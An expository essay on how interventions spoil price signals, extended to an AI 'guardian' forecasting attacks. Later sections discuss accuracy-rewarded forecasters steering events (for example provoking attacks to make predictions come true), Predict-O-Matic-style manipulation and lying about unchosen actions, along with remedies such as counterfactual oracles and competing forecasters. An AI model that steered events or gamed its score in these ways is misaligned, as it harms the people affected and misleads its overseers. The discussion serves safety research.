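Bond, Goldstein and Prescott study a regulator that decides whether to rescue a firm, such as a bank, after looking at its share price. Suppose a rescue adds 3 to a firm's value, but costs the regulator enough that it wants to rescue only firms worth less than 5. Traders know exactly what each firm is worth, and the regulator hopes to learn this from the price.

A firm worth 4 should get a rescue, and traders who expect one will pay 7 for the firm. A firm worth 7 should get no help, and traders will also pay 7 for it. A regulator who sees a price of 7 therefore can't tell whether the firm is worth 4 or 7. Every price between 5 and 8 is ambiguous in the same way.

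If the regulator has no other information, it has to treat all firms with a price of 7 alike. Rescuing them makes the sound firm worth 10, and not rescuing them leaves the weak firm at 4, so either way 7 is the wrong price for one of them. Rescuing at random doesn't help, because with a chance *q* of rescue the two firms are worth 4 + 3*q* and 7 + 3*q*, which are never equal.

So the two firms can't have the same price. But if every firm had a different price, the regulator would know which ones were weak and would rescue them, and then the firms worth 4 and 7 would both be worth 7 again. No set of prices is consistent with what the regulator would do after seeing them. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers refuse to quote prices for some firms because they would lose money trading them.

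Siemroth (2018), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, calls this a self-defeating prophecy. Traders who sell a weak bank's bonds cheaply get too little, because the low price leads the regulator to guarantee the bank, while traders who buy at a high price pay too much, because the regulator then sees no need for a guarantee. Siemroth finds that noise, such as trades by people who just need cash, can sometimes solve the problem, because noisy prices don't reveal everything informed traders know and so leave them a reason to trade. But he shows that self-defeating prophecies can still occur in noisy markets.

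The ambiguity arises because the rescue makes weak banks look like sound ones. If the regulator closed weak banks instead, their shares would lose value, so weaker banks would always have lower prices and the regulator could work out each bank's condition. Similarly, if a guardian's crackdowns made the most dangerous groups even more dangerous, the guardian could easily interpret a market's estimates.

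There is some evidence that real prices behave like those in the example. Bond and colleagues cite a study of American banks which found that the price of a weak bank's debt rises after an unexpectedly poor rating from examiners, presumably because investors expect the regulator to step in.

### How much the regulator must know for itself

Suppose the regulator also has its own estimate of each firm's value, which can be too high or too low by up to a known amount. The outcome depends on whether that maximum error is below 1.5, half the gain from a rescue.

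If the error in its estimate is small enough, the regulator can do exactly what it wants. With a maximum error of 0.5, its estimate for a firm worth 4 is between 3.5 and 4.5, and its estimate for a firm worth 7 is between 6.5 and 7.5. The price of 7 means the firm is worth either 4 or 7, and the regulator can tell which from its estimate.

If the maximum error is just below 1.5, the regulator may still succeed, but traders can also cause mistakes by expecting them. Suppose traders expect the regulator to rescue some firms worth slightly more than 5. They will pay more for those firms, which then have the same price as weak firms not far below them in value. The regulator's estimate can't always distinguish firms so close in value, so the regulator rescues some that it should have left alone. Bond and colleagues find that share prices can lead to too many rescues in this way, while prices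 of debt, which gains little more value once a firm is healthy enough to repay it, can lead to too few.

If the maximum error is above 1.5, the regulator can't carry out its preferred policy at all. With an error of up to 2, an estimate of 5.5 is compatible with both firms. In this example no equilibrium exists, just as when the regulator had no information of its own.

The regulator still needs to investigate, even though the traders in this model know everything about the firms. Its own information is useful mainly for separating the part of the price due to the firm from the part due to the expected rescue.

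### What a moderate risk estimate means for a guardian

For a guardian the scale is reversed, since a low number is good news. Suppose a prediction market puts the chance of an attack by a group at 0.3. The group may be a mild threat, with a 0.3 chance of attacking if left alone. Or it may be a grave threat, with a 0.8 chance of attacking if left alone, and traders expect the guardian to reduce that chance to 0.3. An official who read 0.3 as the chance of an attack if the group is left alone might cancel the operation that the traders were counting on.

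In this case the guardian's action cuts the risk by 0.5, so its own estimate would have to be within 0.25 of the truth to separate the two groups. If its action could only cut the risk from 0.4 to 0.3, the estimate would have to be within 0.05. Weaker interventions therefore require more accurate estimates, though a mistake also does less harm.

In a model of China's financial markets, Brunnermeier, Sockin and Xiong (2017) show that heavy government intervention can lead investors to seek information about the government's trading instead of the assets. People who bet on attacks could likewise earn more by studying the guardian's habits than by studying militants.

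### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is for an authority to gather its own information, preferably not from the people it may have to rescue. *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) recounts that executives of Anglo Irish Bank lied when the Irish government asked them how large the bank's losses were.

Watching several prices helps only in some cases. Bond and colleagues show that a regulator who follows both shares and debt can avoid the self-sustaining mistakes, but following both doesn't help a regulator whose own estimate is poor. A guardian that compared a prediction market with the price of terrorism insurance would have the same difficulty, because both would reflect the protection people expected from the guardian. Woodford prefers indicators that respond directly to the causes of inflation over those that reflect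 what people expect. Traces of an engineered virus in sewage would give a guardian the first kind of indicator, because they don't depend on whether anyone expects the guardian to contain the outbreak.

Another remedy is to open a second market, in a contract that pays 1 if the regulator rescues the firm and 0 if it doesn't. If the share price is 7 and the contract costs 1, the regulator can subtract the 3 that a rescue adds and conclude that the firm is worth 4 without one. If the contract costs 0, the firm is worth 7. Bond and colleagues prove that this works no matter how poor the regulator's own information is.

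The contract would work badly for a guardian. It can pay out only if everyone can verify whether the guardian intervened, which rules out secret operations. A high price would also warn a group that a raid was coming. And to get from 0.3 back to 0.8, the guardian would have to know how much its action reduces the risk, which researchers on drone strikes have found hard to estimate.

Alternatively, the regulator could commit in advance to a rule based on the price. In the example, it could rescue every firm priced below 6, none priced above 7, and those in between with a probability of 7 minus the price. A firm worth 4 would then be priced at 6.25, because it would have a 75% chance of rescue (4 + 0.75 × 3 = 6.25). A firm worth 7 would still be priced at 7. The regulator can now infer each firm's worth without a rescue from its price, but it must leave the firm worth 4 without help a quarter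 of the time and needlessly rescue a firm worth 6 a quarter of the time. Bond and colleagues prove that any such rule must depart from the regulator's preferred policy over a range of firm values at least as wide as the gain from a rescue. A guardian with a rule like this would have to let some grave threats go ahead to keep the market informative.

Bond and Goldstein propose a milder commitment, to rely on the price somewhat less than it seems to deserve. An earlier version of their paper, Bond and Goldstein (2011), explains why this can help. In its model, traders dislike risk, and each knows only a little about the firm. When the government supports weak firms based on its own private information, it removes some of the risk that traders face from the firm's value. They then trade more aggressively on what they know, which makes the price more informative. Support based only on the price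 has no such effect, because traders can also see the price and have already allowed for it.

The government should therefore give its own information slightly too much weight. A small departure from the ideal weights barely worsens its decisions but makes the price noticeably more informative. The government should still use the price, since otherwise making it more informative would be pointless. Bond and Goldstein suggest that a government could commit itself by appointing an official who is overconfident about his own information. A guardian's builders could make the same commitment more easily, by setting the weights in its software.

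But this result applies to mild interventions. Bond and Goldstein's simulations suggest that it holds when the government offsets up to 30% of a firm's shortfall, and often when it offsets much more. The guardian in the running example removes five-sixths of the risk. When an intervention is that strong, errors in the authority's private information can become the main risk that traders face, and they could trade less if the authority relied on that information more.

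Economists also disagree about whether the authority should publish what it knows. Bond and Goldstein find that, when interventions are mild, a government should reveal its goals but not its information about the firm, because publishing that information would leave traders with less of an advantage to trade on. In Siemroth's model, publishing the information usually helps, especially when policy has a large effect on prices, because it removes traders' uncertainty about policy. A guardian's interventions would be large, which favors publishing, but neither model includes an enemy who reads what the authority publishes.

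### People who know and stay silent

Someone with important information may decide not to trade on it. Suppose an investor knows that a firm is worth 4 while everyone else thinks it is worth 6. She could borrow shares, sell them for 6 and buy them back for 4, for a profit of 2. But if a large sale alerts the regulator and leads to a rescue, the shares will be worth 7 and she will lose 1. Selling is worthwhile only if the chance of a rescue is below two-thirds.

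*Selloffs, bailouts, and feedback* (Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor, 2017) analyzes how intervention by an authority makes private information less valuable, because a firm's initial condition no longer determines what its shares will be worth. Informed investors are therefore reluctant to make large trades when a firm is in bad condition, which is when the authority most needs their information. *Feedback Effects* (Edmans et al.) describes an opposite effect for good news. When managers use prices to make better decisions, the firm's value goes up, so buying on good news becomes more profitable. A guardian that relied on a market might therefore receive reassuring news more readily than alarming news.

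Boleslavsky and colleagues conclude that the authority has to choose between getting information from the market and using it. They show that the authority can make some people better off and nobody worse off by committing to intervene less often when the market indicates that intervention would do the most good, and more often when it indicates that intervention is unnecessary. An unreliable process for intervening, or a biased official, could have the same benefit. This recommendation is uncomfortable for a guardian because the cases where intervention would do the most good include the worst attacks.

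The comparison with investors fits people who bet on attacks, since they lose their money if the guardian acts on their information. It fits much less well for a neighbor who reports a plot because she wants somebody to stop it, since she has more reason to speak up if the guardian is effective. A guardian could also pay informants for evidence rather than for correct predictions, so that they earn the same whether or not the attack happens.

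Some people, such as a militia that hoped to see a rival raided, would have their own reasons for wanting the guardian to act. *Trading for Bailouts* (Ahnert, Machado and Pereira, 2022) finds that traders with a large private stake in a bailout make the market less informative and bailouts less efficient. If a single trader has most of the information, he may hide it or manipulate the price. Even so, *Listen to the market, hear the best policy decision, but don't always choose it* (Reinstein and Song, 2019) shows that policymakers should generally respond to the market, though under some conditions they must commit in advance to how they will respond.

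### When the guardian makes its own forecasts

Much of this trouble disappears if the guardian produces the forecasts itself. The central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand already do something similar. They project the economy's future based on how they intend to set interest rates, as Woodford describes in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*. A guardian that calculated a 0.3 chance of attack would know whether that number reflected a mild threat or a grave one that it planned to stop. It wouldn't have to guess what traders expected it to do, or rely on traders who might hide information to make a profit.

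The same problem can arise inside the guardian if one component makes the forecasts and another orders the arrests. If the forecasting component passes on only the 0.3, the component that orders arrests is in the same position as the regulator looking at a price of 7. It needs both conditional forecasts, 0.8 if the guardian leaves the group alone and 0.3 if it acts.

The guardian would probably also learn from news reports, markets and public discussion, which would repeat its own announcements if people trusted it. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices*, warn that the better a central bank manages market beliefs, the more it will see "merely its own reflection" in prices. They cite a study of five countries with inflation targets, including Britain and Canada, where long-term inflation forecasts no longer moved with actual inflation. The central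 banks had succeeded in keeping expectations steady, but this made the forecasts a poor source of news about the economy. If everyone just repeated the guardian's estimate of a group, their agreement would not be evidence that the estimate was right.

A guardian that can forecast an event may still not know what an intervention would do. *Financial Regulation and AI* (2025) shows that a purely predictive model can still help a regulator who already knows the effect of intervening in a particular market, because the regulator can use the model to find where the intervention is most needed. A guardian might have this knowledge about a well-tested vaccine, but probably not about a raid on an unfamiliar group.

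Engineers could also misread the guardian's records. Woodford points out that an indicator may fail to predict inflation because the central bank is already responding to it correctly. Suppose groups that buy a certain chemical are especially dangerous, but the guardian arrests the organizers of every such group, so buyers attack no more often than anyone else. Engineers who refit the model to these records might drop chemical purchases as a useless indicator, and the guardian would then stop making the arrests that had been preventing attacks.

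## Whether a forecaster rewarded for accuracy will steer events

A guardian that makes its own forecasts doesn't need traders, but its builders still have to train it, and the obvious method is to reward accuracy. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) examine how rewards can affect an *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions. Even an isolated oracle affects the world through its answers, so rewards may lead it to choose answers for their effects. A guardian can affect events through arrests as well as forecasts.

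### The argument in four premises

1. The builders grade the forecaster on accuracy.
2. Its forecasts affect the events they are about.
3. It can predict those effects.
4. It announces whatever it expects to earn the best grade.

If all four conditions hold, the forecaster will favor forecasts that make events easier to predict, even if it has no malice and no interest in the events themselves.

Arrests might enrage another group, raising its chance of attacking from 0.2 to 0.9. A forecast of 0.2 would be correct if the guardian left the group alone, and a forecast of 0.9 would be correct if it made the arrests. But the first has an expected Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the second has a better one of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So the guardian announces 0.9 and makes the arrests. Across 100 such groups, it should expect 90 attacks instead of 20. If arrests raised the chance only to 0.7, the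 guardian would leave the group alone, but only because 0.21 is a worse score than 0.16, not because it wanted to prevent an attack.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital case in which no forecast is correct. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. The prediction with the best expected score is exactly 70%, which does not trigger the care. It is 20 points too low and scores 0.13, where lower is better. Any prediction that triggered the care would be at least 50 points too high and score 0.41 or worse. The best-scoring prediction therefore leads, on average, to 90 deaths per 100 of these patients, compared with 20 if they had received the extra care.

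The guardian in the running example would do the same. Its best-scoring forecast is exactly 0.5, which is too low to trigger arrests, so the chance of attack stays at 0.6. The advantage is tiny, since 0.5 scores 0.25 and 0.501 scores 0.2508, but a forecaster that maximizes its score will still choose 0.5.

### How far a forecast can pull events

In another of Armstrong's examples, a perverse donor has written a charity a check for £1 million and could give up to £2 million. Before handing it over, he asks the charity to predict the gift, and then gives £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0. If he gave £1 more instead, up to his limit, the only accurate prediction would be £2 million. Neither answer depends on the original £1 million, and both would be the same if he adjusted the gift by a penny instead of a pound. A self-confirming forecast can therefore be arbitrarily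 far from what would have happened without it.

Donors don't behave like this, and Armstrong accepts that most self-confirming forecasts probably just nudge events that could have gone either way. He is more worried about forecasts that make people try something new. Suppose the owner of a company that earns $100,000 a year asks an AI for next year's profit, and it answers zero. The owner assumes the AI has foreseen some disaster and closes the company, so the profit is zero. If the AI had answered $10 million, the owner might have canceled every safe project and bet the company on the one risky project that could earn that much. A guardian's forecasts could easily have effects this large, because a government told of a 90% chance of a coup may do things it would never otherwise consider.

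### Whether training would produce such a forecaster

The fourth premise is the most disputed. In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski published a story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about whether a machine built only to predict accurately would end up manipulating people. In one case from the discussion that followed, someone often asks the machine what he is going to do, and then tends to do what it predicts. At first the machine predicts his behavior as it would anyone else's. Its predictions make his behavior a little more regular, and it learns from that. It gradually settles on the predictions that work best as suggestions, and so steers him without ever planning to.

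Engineers usually train models by *gradient descent*, making many small changes to the parameters, each of which would have reduced the error on the recorded outcomes. The method treats those outcomes as fixed, so it doesn't reward a forecast for changing them. For the group with correct forecasts of 0.2 and 0.9, such training would lead to one or the other depending on where the model started, rather than on whether the result was 20 attacks or 90.

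Hudson lists four ways in which a preference could still arise:

- The trained model may itself search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score.
- Something other than gradient descent may select among whole models, such as a training method that copies the most successful ones, or competition between companies.
- A model that learned only from historical data may behave differently once its forecasts can influence events.
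- Builders may develop powerful models without using gradient descent at all.

Selection among whole models seems the hardest of these to avoid. Suppose an agency tests ten guardians and keeps the one with the best Brier score. If some have settled on a forecast of 0.2 for the group above and others on 0.9, the agency will keep one that provokes attacks, even though no step in its training rewarded provocation. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) gives a starker example, in which an algorithm scrambles a model's parameters after every failure and leaves them alone after every success. The models that survive for long will be those that keep succeeding, including by arranging their own later successes.

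The third premise may also require less than it seems to. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* points out that a forecaster could know nothing about itself except that its predictions always seem to come true. If it then learned it was about to predict a riot, it would have a reason to expect one.

### How inaccurate the best-scoring forecast would be

Hudson had earlier studied the problem with Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and Emery Cooper in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule (one under which no other forecast ties with the honest one), some situations have exactly one correct forecast, yet another forecast scores better. If the response function is smooth and drawn at random from a reasonably spread-out distribution, the chance that the best-scoring forecast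 is also correct is zero, unless that forecast is at the edge of the scale.

For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring forecast away from the edges satisfies

announced chance − actual chance = slope × (announced chance − 0.5),

where the slope is how far the actual chance moves for each unit of change in the forecast. (In the coin example, the miss of 7.5 points is 0.3 × 0.25.) A guardian's slope is usually negative, since a higher forecast leads to more arrests. Take the guardian that makes arrests with a probability equal to its forecast, so that the correct forecast for the original group is 0.4. Its best-scoring forecast is 0.425, which leads to slightly more arrests and a 0.3875 chance of attack. Steering reduces the number of attacks here. But for a group with a 0.9 chance of attacking if left alone and 0.7 if the guardian acts, the correct forecast is 0.75 and the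 best-scoring one is about 0.71. The guardian understates the danger to avoid making arrests, and the chance of attack rises to nearly 0.76.

Builders could try to fix this with a better scoring rule. For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the builders know a limit on the slope, they can choose a proper scoring rule whose best forecast is as close as they like to the chance that results. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has extremely uneven stakes, like paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. An AI trained with such a rule might forecast badly wherever little was at stake. If several forecasts are correct, the forecaster will still prefer either the highest or the lowest of them. The result doesn't cover a guardian with a sharp threshold, because there the slope has no limit.

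Even this fix is impossible when there are three or more outcomes. Whatever proper scoring rule the builders choose, some response within the limit will make the highest-scoring forecast wrong by more than a certain amount, and that amount shrinks only in proportion to the forecaster's influence. A guardian asked to forecast "no attack", "a failed attack" or "a successful attack" would already face this problem.

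Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using the Brier score and 1,000 random linear response functions, of which 948 gave results in time. The best-scoring forecast missed the resulting probabilities by a distance of 0.10 on average, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the cases, it missed by the equivalent of about ten points or more. These misses didn't require a specially designed case such as a perverse donor, but the response functions were invented, so the figures can't be carried over to a real guardian.

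### Grading only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which is rewarded only for forecasts that nobody reads. A random device decides whether each answer is hidden. Usually the oracle shuts down and people then read its answer. Occasionally, say 1% of the time, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and grades the answer. Since the oracle can gain only in the hidden cases, it should always answer as if nobody will read it. An unread forecast can't affect the event, so a proper scoring rule rewards honesty again. This holds if nobody can tamper with the automatic grader and the oracle cares only about its grade.

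Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a published forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8, and the only correct public forecast was 10.5. The network learned to predict 6 for such a company, so its error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden, but its public forecasts stayed wrong.

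The design is supposed to work that way, and it suits a guardian surprisingly well. In the running example, the oracle would forecast a 0.6 chance of attack, the guardian would make the arrests, and the chance would fall to 0.1. The forecast wouldn't match how often attacks followed, but the official would learn from it how likely an attack would have been without intervention.

The drawback is that the guardian must do nothing in the hidden cases. If it hides 1% of its forecasts about 1,000 such groups, it leaves ten alone and should expect six attacks from them instead of one. The oracle also can't predict what arrests would achieve unless officials sometimes make arrests without having read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests it in the hidden cases.

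They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first oracle would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second. A commenter on Wei Dai's post notes that this could happen unintentionally if several organizations each ran their own oracle. Suppose two agencies forecast the profit of the company above, and each independently hides 1% of its answers. When one answer is hidden, the public can nearly always read the other, so each oracle learns from profits that the other has raised. Both would end up forecasting about 10.4, close to the self-confirming 10.5 and far from 6. The agencies could avoid this by hiding their answers at the same times, but rival governments might not agree to do so.

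Wei Dai thinks it is wrong or misleading to call the counterfactual oracle both safe and useful, and raises several other problems. For example, the oracle might predict that a hostile government will have taken over the grading system by the time of the outcome, and give the answer that government would reward. Training might also produce a model that cares about something other than its grade on the current question, and hiding some of its answers would not prevent that.

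### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy lets people read every forecast but changes how forecasters are scored. Two or more forecasters state the chance of each outcome under each action the official could take. The official picks an action, and each forecaster's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. An action that makes events easier to predict makes them easier for all the forecasters, so none of them gains by pushing the official toward it.

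In the hospital example, a single forecaster asked for both numbers would score best by saying 90% without extra care and, falsely, something higher with it. The hospital would then withhold the care, and the forecaster's expected Brier score would be 0.09 instead of the 0.16 it could expect from honesty. Suppose instead that this forecaster says 90% and 95%, while a rival honestly says 90% and 20%. If the hospital believes the more hopeful forecast for each action, it gives the care, and the liar loses with an expected Brier score of 0.72 to the rival's 0.16. This rule doesn't reward excessive optimism either, because a forecaster who promised too much would also lose to an honest rival.

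Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters and a decision rule of this kind, the official takes the best action in every equilibrium, and that no other type of symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can achieve this. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way became better at predicting the results of the chosen action, because they influenced the choice, but worse at predicting the results of actions in general. The simulated official's results also stopped improving early. Competition prevented this and removed steering that a model had already learned. It removed the steering fastest when the two competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the model. That is encouraging, because real forecasters won't all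 know the same things, although the experiment was much simpler than the decisions a police force faces.

Hudson's method addresses influence that works through the official's choice. If militants also read the forecasts, a forecaster with enough influence could still gain by moving events toward its own forecast and away from its rival's. Two copies of the same AI might also cooperate instead of competing. They couldn't both raise their scores that way, since the scores add up to zero, but the proof doesn't cover AIs with goals other than a good score.

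### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, want to remove the incentive during training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an AI on a fixed collection of data to give the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from those data and some neutral starting assumptions. The data distinguish "a newspaper reported a plot" from "there was a plot", so the AI learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. No part of the training may reward or select a version of the AI for what its forecasts cause. Under this rule, the agency in the earlier example could not keep the guardian with the best record.

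Events that follow a forecast can still enter a later version's training data as ordinary records. The later version would therefore learn from a world that the earlier one had changed, as in ordinary retraining, but it could treat the earlier forecasts as causes of those events.

The predictor has to treat a released forecast as an *intervention*, something that a person or program sets from outside. If people see a careful guardian release a forecast of 0.9, they can infer that it had alarming evidence. But when the predictor works out what releasing 0.9 would cause, it must not make that inference, because picking a number doesn't change the evidence. With this in place, Bengio and colleagues can say when a forecast is consistent with its own effects:

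*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(*Q̃*(*y* | *x*) = *q*)).

Here *y* is the event, *x* is the information in the question, *Q* is the predictor's probability, and *Q̃* is the forecast that the system releases. The "do" marks an intervention. The released forecast must equal the probability that the predictor gives the event if that forecast is released. This is the condition for a correct forecast, R(*p*) = *p*, with the predictor's estimate in place of the true response function. If the predictor is wrong about how militants react to warnings, its consistent forecasts will be wrong too.

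An outer program called the *scaffold*, rather than the predictor, chooses *q*, and it must use explicit criteria that people can audit. If several numbers satisfy the equation, the scaffold could release the one with the lowest predicted chance of some specified harm. If none does, it can release one that roughly minimizes the difference between the two sides. A guardrail withholds a forecast if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the chance of that harm too much.

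Bengio and colleagues prove that the perfect reasoner's probabilities are *consequence-invariant*, meaning roughly that they don't change if someone swaps futures that the starting assumptions treat as interchangeable. They illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. When the released forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, the marker's chance of moving right equals the forecast. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, and a predictor trying to steer the marker could take it almost anywhere. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat left and right as mirror images, so it can't drive the marker toward +10 from every position. But it could always push the marker back toward 0, because that rule stays the same when left and right are swapped. Peace and war are hardly mirror images, so the requirement may rule out much less for a guardian than for the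 marker.

Their main theorem shows that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor by accident is at most *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar error, and *C* is the most that training can multiply such a share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines. The difficulty is in finding *C* and *R*, neither of which can be computed directly in practice, as Bengio and colleagues concede.

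They argue that *R* is tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. For example, a predictor guarding a chatbot might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for the chatbot to seriously harm them all. If each of those 10,000 errors had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all of them would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because a model with one mistaken idea may make the same error thousands of times. The more serious problem is that a guardian might cause harm with a single error, as in the game of two frightened governments, where one alarm was enough to start a war. The theorem doesn't cover such harms.

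LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explicitly limits its argument to hidden goals in the predictor itself. The argument does not cover honest mistakes, misuse or larger systems built on the predictor, such as a guardian. The predictor is also still a design. The paper states what the data labeling must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and leaves the experiments to future work.

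### Choosing a forecast means choosing a future

Suppose the disinterested predictor works perfectly, and the scaffold has to release a forecast about the group with consistent forecasts of 0.2 and 0.9. A scaffold designed to minimize attacks releases 0.2, so a hundred such groups carry out about 20 attacks instead of 90. This is a much better outcome than the forecaster rewarded for accuracy would produce, but it is still steering, because the scaffold follows a rule somebody wrote for choosing one future over another. Bengio and colleagues accept this and say that any such choice should be explicit. If their design works, it removes hidden steering by the predictor, but the scaffold still steers openly.

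Open steering can go wrong too, even under a rule that looks neutral. In the running example no forecast is consistent, so the scaffold picks the one with the smallest mismatch. The mismatch is 0.1 at a forecast of 0.5, and more than 0.4 at any forecast high enough to trigger arrests. The scaffold therefore releases 0.5, and the guardian leaves the group alone. Across a hundred such groups, the expected number of attacks is 60, whereas arrests would have cut it to 10. In Hudson's hospital, the same rule releases 70%, and 90 patients in a hundred die. A forecaster that aimed to maximize its accuracy would have chosen the same forecasts, although no part of this system has that aim.

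The guardrail would not catch the mistake, because it compares releasing a forecast with saying nothing. Saying nothing would also lead to no arrests, so by this comparison releasing 0.5 adds no danger. Bengio and colleagues point out that their framework assumes withholding a forecast is the cautious option, and that situations where silence is risky need separate analysis. Silence will often be risky for a guardian. LawZero says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", which may be true of hidden goals, but a scaffold that always chooses the most consistent number can give up a lot of safety. It would do better to request a conditional forecast from the predictor and leave the decision to someone authorized to make it.

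A rule that aims directly at safety still needs a definition of harm. Suppose an official asks whether emergency rule will still be in force next year. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 could both be consistent, because ministries would plan for emergency rule and keep it going after the first but not the second. If attacks are slightly rarer under emergency rule, a scaffold that counts only attacks as harm will release 0.9. An auditor could at least find the scaffold's rule in the code and object to it, which would be much harder with a preference encoded in a model's parameters. But the auditor would have to realize that a rule for choosing between forecasts could determine whether a country stays under emergency rule.

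## Forecasts stated for each possible action, and how to test them

An official deciding whether to arrest a group's organizers needs a probability of attack for each option, such as 0.6 without arrests and 0.1 with them, rather than a single probability. This kind of forecast stays correct whatever the guardian then does, so the guardian no longer has to toss a coin or leave dangerous groups alone to make its forecast come true.

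In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij work out when stating a forecast for each possible action is sure to succeed. In their very simplified example of an epidemic, policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 1/2. Distancing always keeps cases low, and without it there are always many. A forecast above 1/2 therefore leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so no single number is correct. Suppose instead that the forecaster gives the chance of many cases as 1 without distancing and 0 with it. The policy makers then choose distancing, and there are few cases, as forecast.

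Their theorem uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. A correct conditional forecast always exists if the forecast can affect the event only through the stated action and nothing hidden influences both the action and the event. If the diagram allows any other connection, some possible pattern of reactions leaves no correct forecast, even a conditional one.

Hidden influences on the choice of action are easy to overlook. Suppose detectives skip a raid whenever an informant privately assures them that a group won't carry out its threats. The groups they skip will attack less than 60% of the time, even if a 60% forecast is exactly right for groups skipped at random.

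### Ways around the stated action

A guardian's forecast could easily reach the attackers by another route. Suppose the guardian correctly forecasts a 0.6 chance of attack if it does nothing, and the forecast leaks to the group. The members realize somebody is watching them, and their chance of attacking if left alone falls to 0.4, so the forecast is no longer correct.

The guardian could try to fix this by treating publication as part of the action. It would then give four probabilities, for acting and not acting, each with and without a public warning. This works if the group reacts only to whether a warning was issued. If the group reacts to the number in the warning, the guardian again has to find a number that stays accurate once announced, and there may not be one. A standard warning that names the group but gives no number would avoid this problem.

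The group may also infer the forecast without seeing it, for example if a minister who has read it cancels a visit or a bank closes the group's account. "If we do nothing" doesn't cover these reactions, so the official's list of actions would have to include them. It does no harm if the members infer the forecast from a raid, because the forecast then influences them through the stated action.

The guardian's existence can also deter people. Suppose the group would have a 0.8 chance of attacking in a world without a guardian, and fear of the guardian lowers this to 0.6 even in a month when it does nothing. The forecast for "if we do nothing" is then 0.6, because the guardian still exists and is only inactive today. The difference between 0.6 and 0.1 measures the benefit of these arrests, but not whether the country is better off with a guardian. If constant surveillance had instead angered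 the group, the chance without a guardian might have been 0.4. Tests on individual groups can't settle whether the country is better off, because all the groups live under the same guardian. Comparisons of individual drone strikes in Pakistan had the same limitation.

Boeken and colleagues concede that their main condition may be hard to justify in practice. For a guardian, the condition seems most plausible when the forecasts are secret and are about people who don't know the guardian is interested in them.

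### The number that nobody checks

If the guardian makes the arrests, the outcome tests only the 0.1. The forecast for not making them could have been 0.6 or 0.99, and no event would contradict it. The guardian could therefore be wrong about that forecast for years even if it is honest, and it has a reason to lie about it if it is trying to get a good score.

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can fix this for a single forecaster if the official always takes the action that looks best. As in Hudson's hospital, the forecaster can gain by lying about the action it wants to prevent. Suppose a group has a 0.3 chance of attacking if left alone and a 0.9 chance if the guardian raids it. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the guardian leaves the group alone and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.21. If it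 instead claims a 0.95 chance of attack without a raid, the guardian raids the group and the forecaster gets a better expected score of 0.09.

Betting markets have the same weakness. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which people bet on the results of each option and the organizers cancel the bets on options that nobody chose. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. A trader knows that solar's chance is 1/3 and agrees with the market about wind. If she corrects only the forecast for solar, the company picks wind, cancels the solar bets and pays her nothing. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company picks solar, the worse investment,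 and pays her for the correction.

Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasts in such a market require every action to have some chance of happening, whatever the forecasts are. If an action can't happen, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same payment for any given forecast, so no payment can make both of them honest.

The decision-maker also has to divide each score by the probability it gave to choosing the action it took. Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions he seldom marks unless those questions count for correspondingly more when he does mark them.

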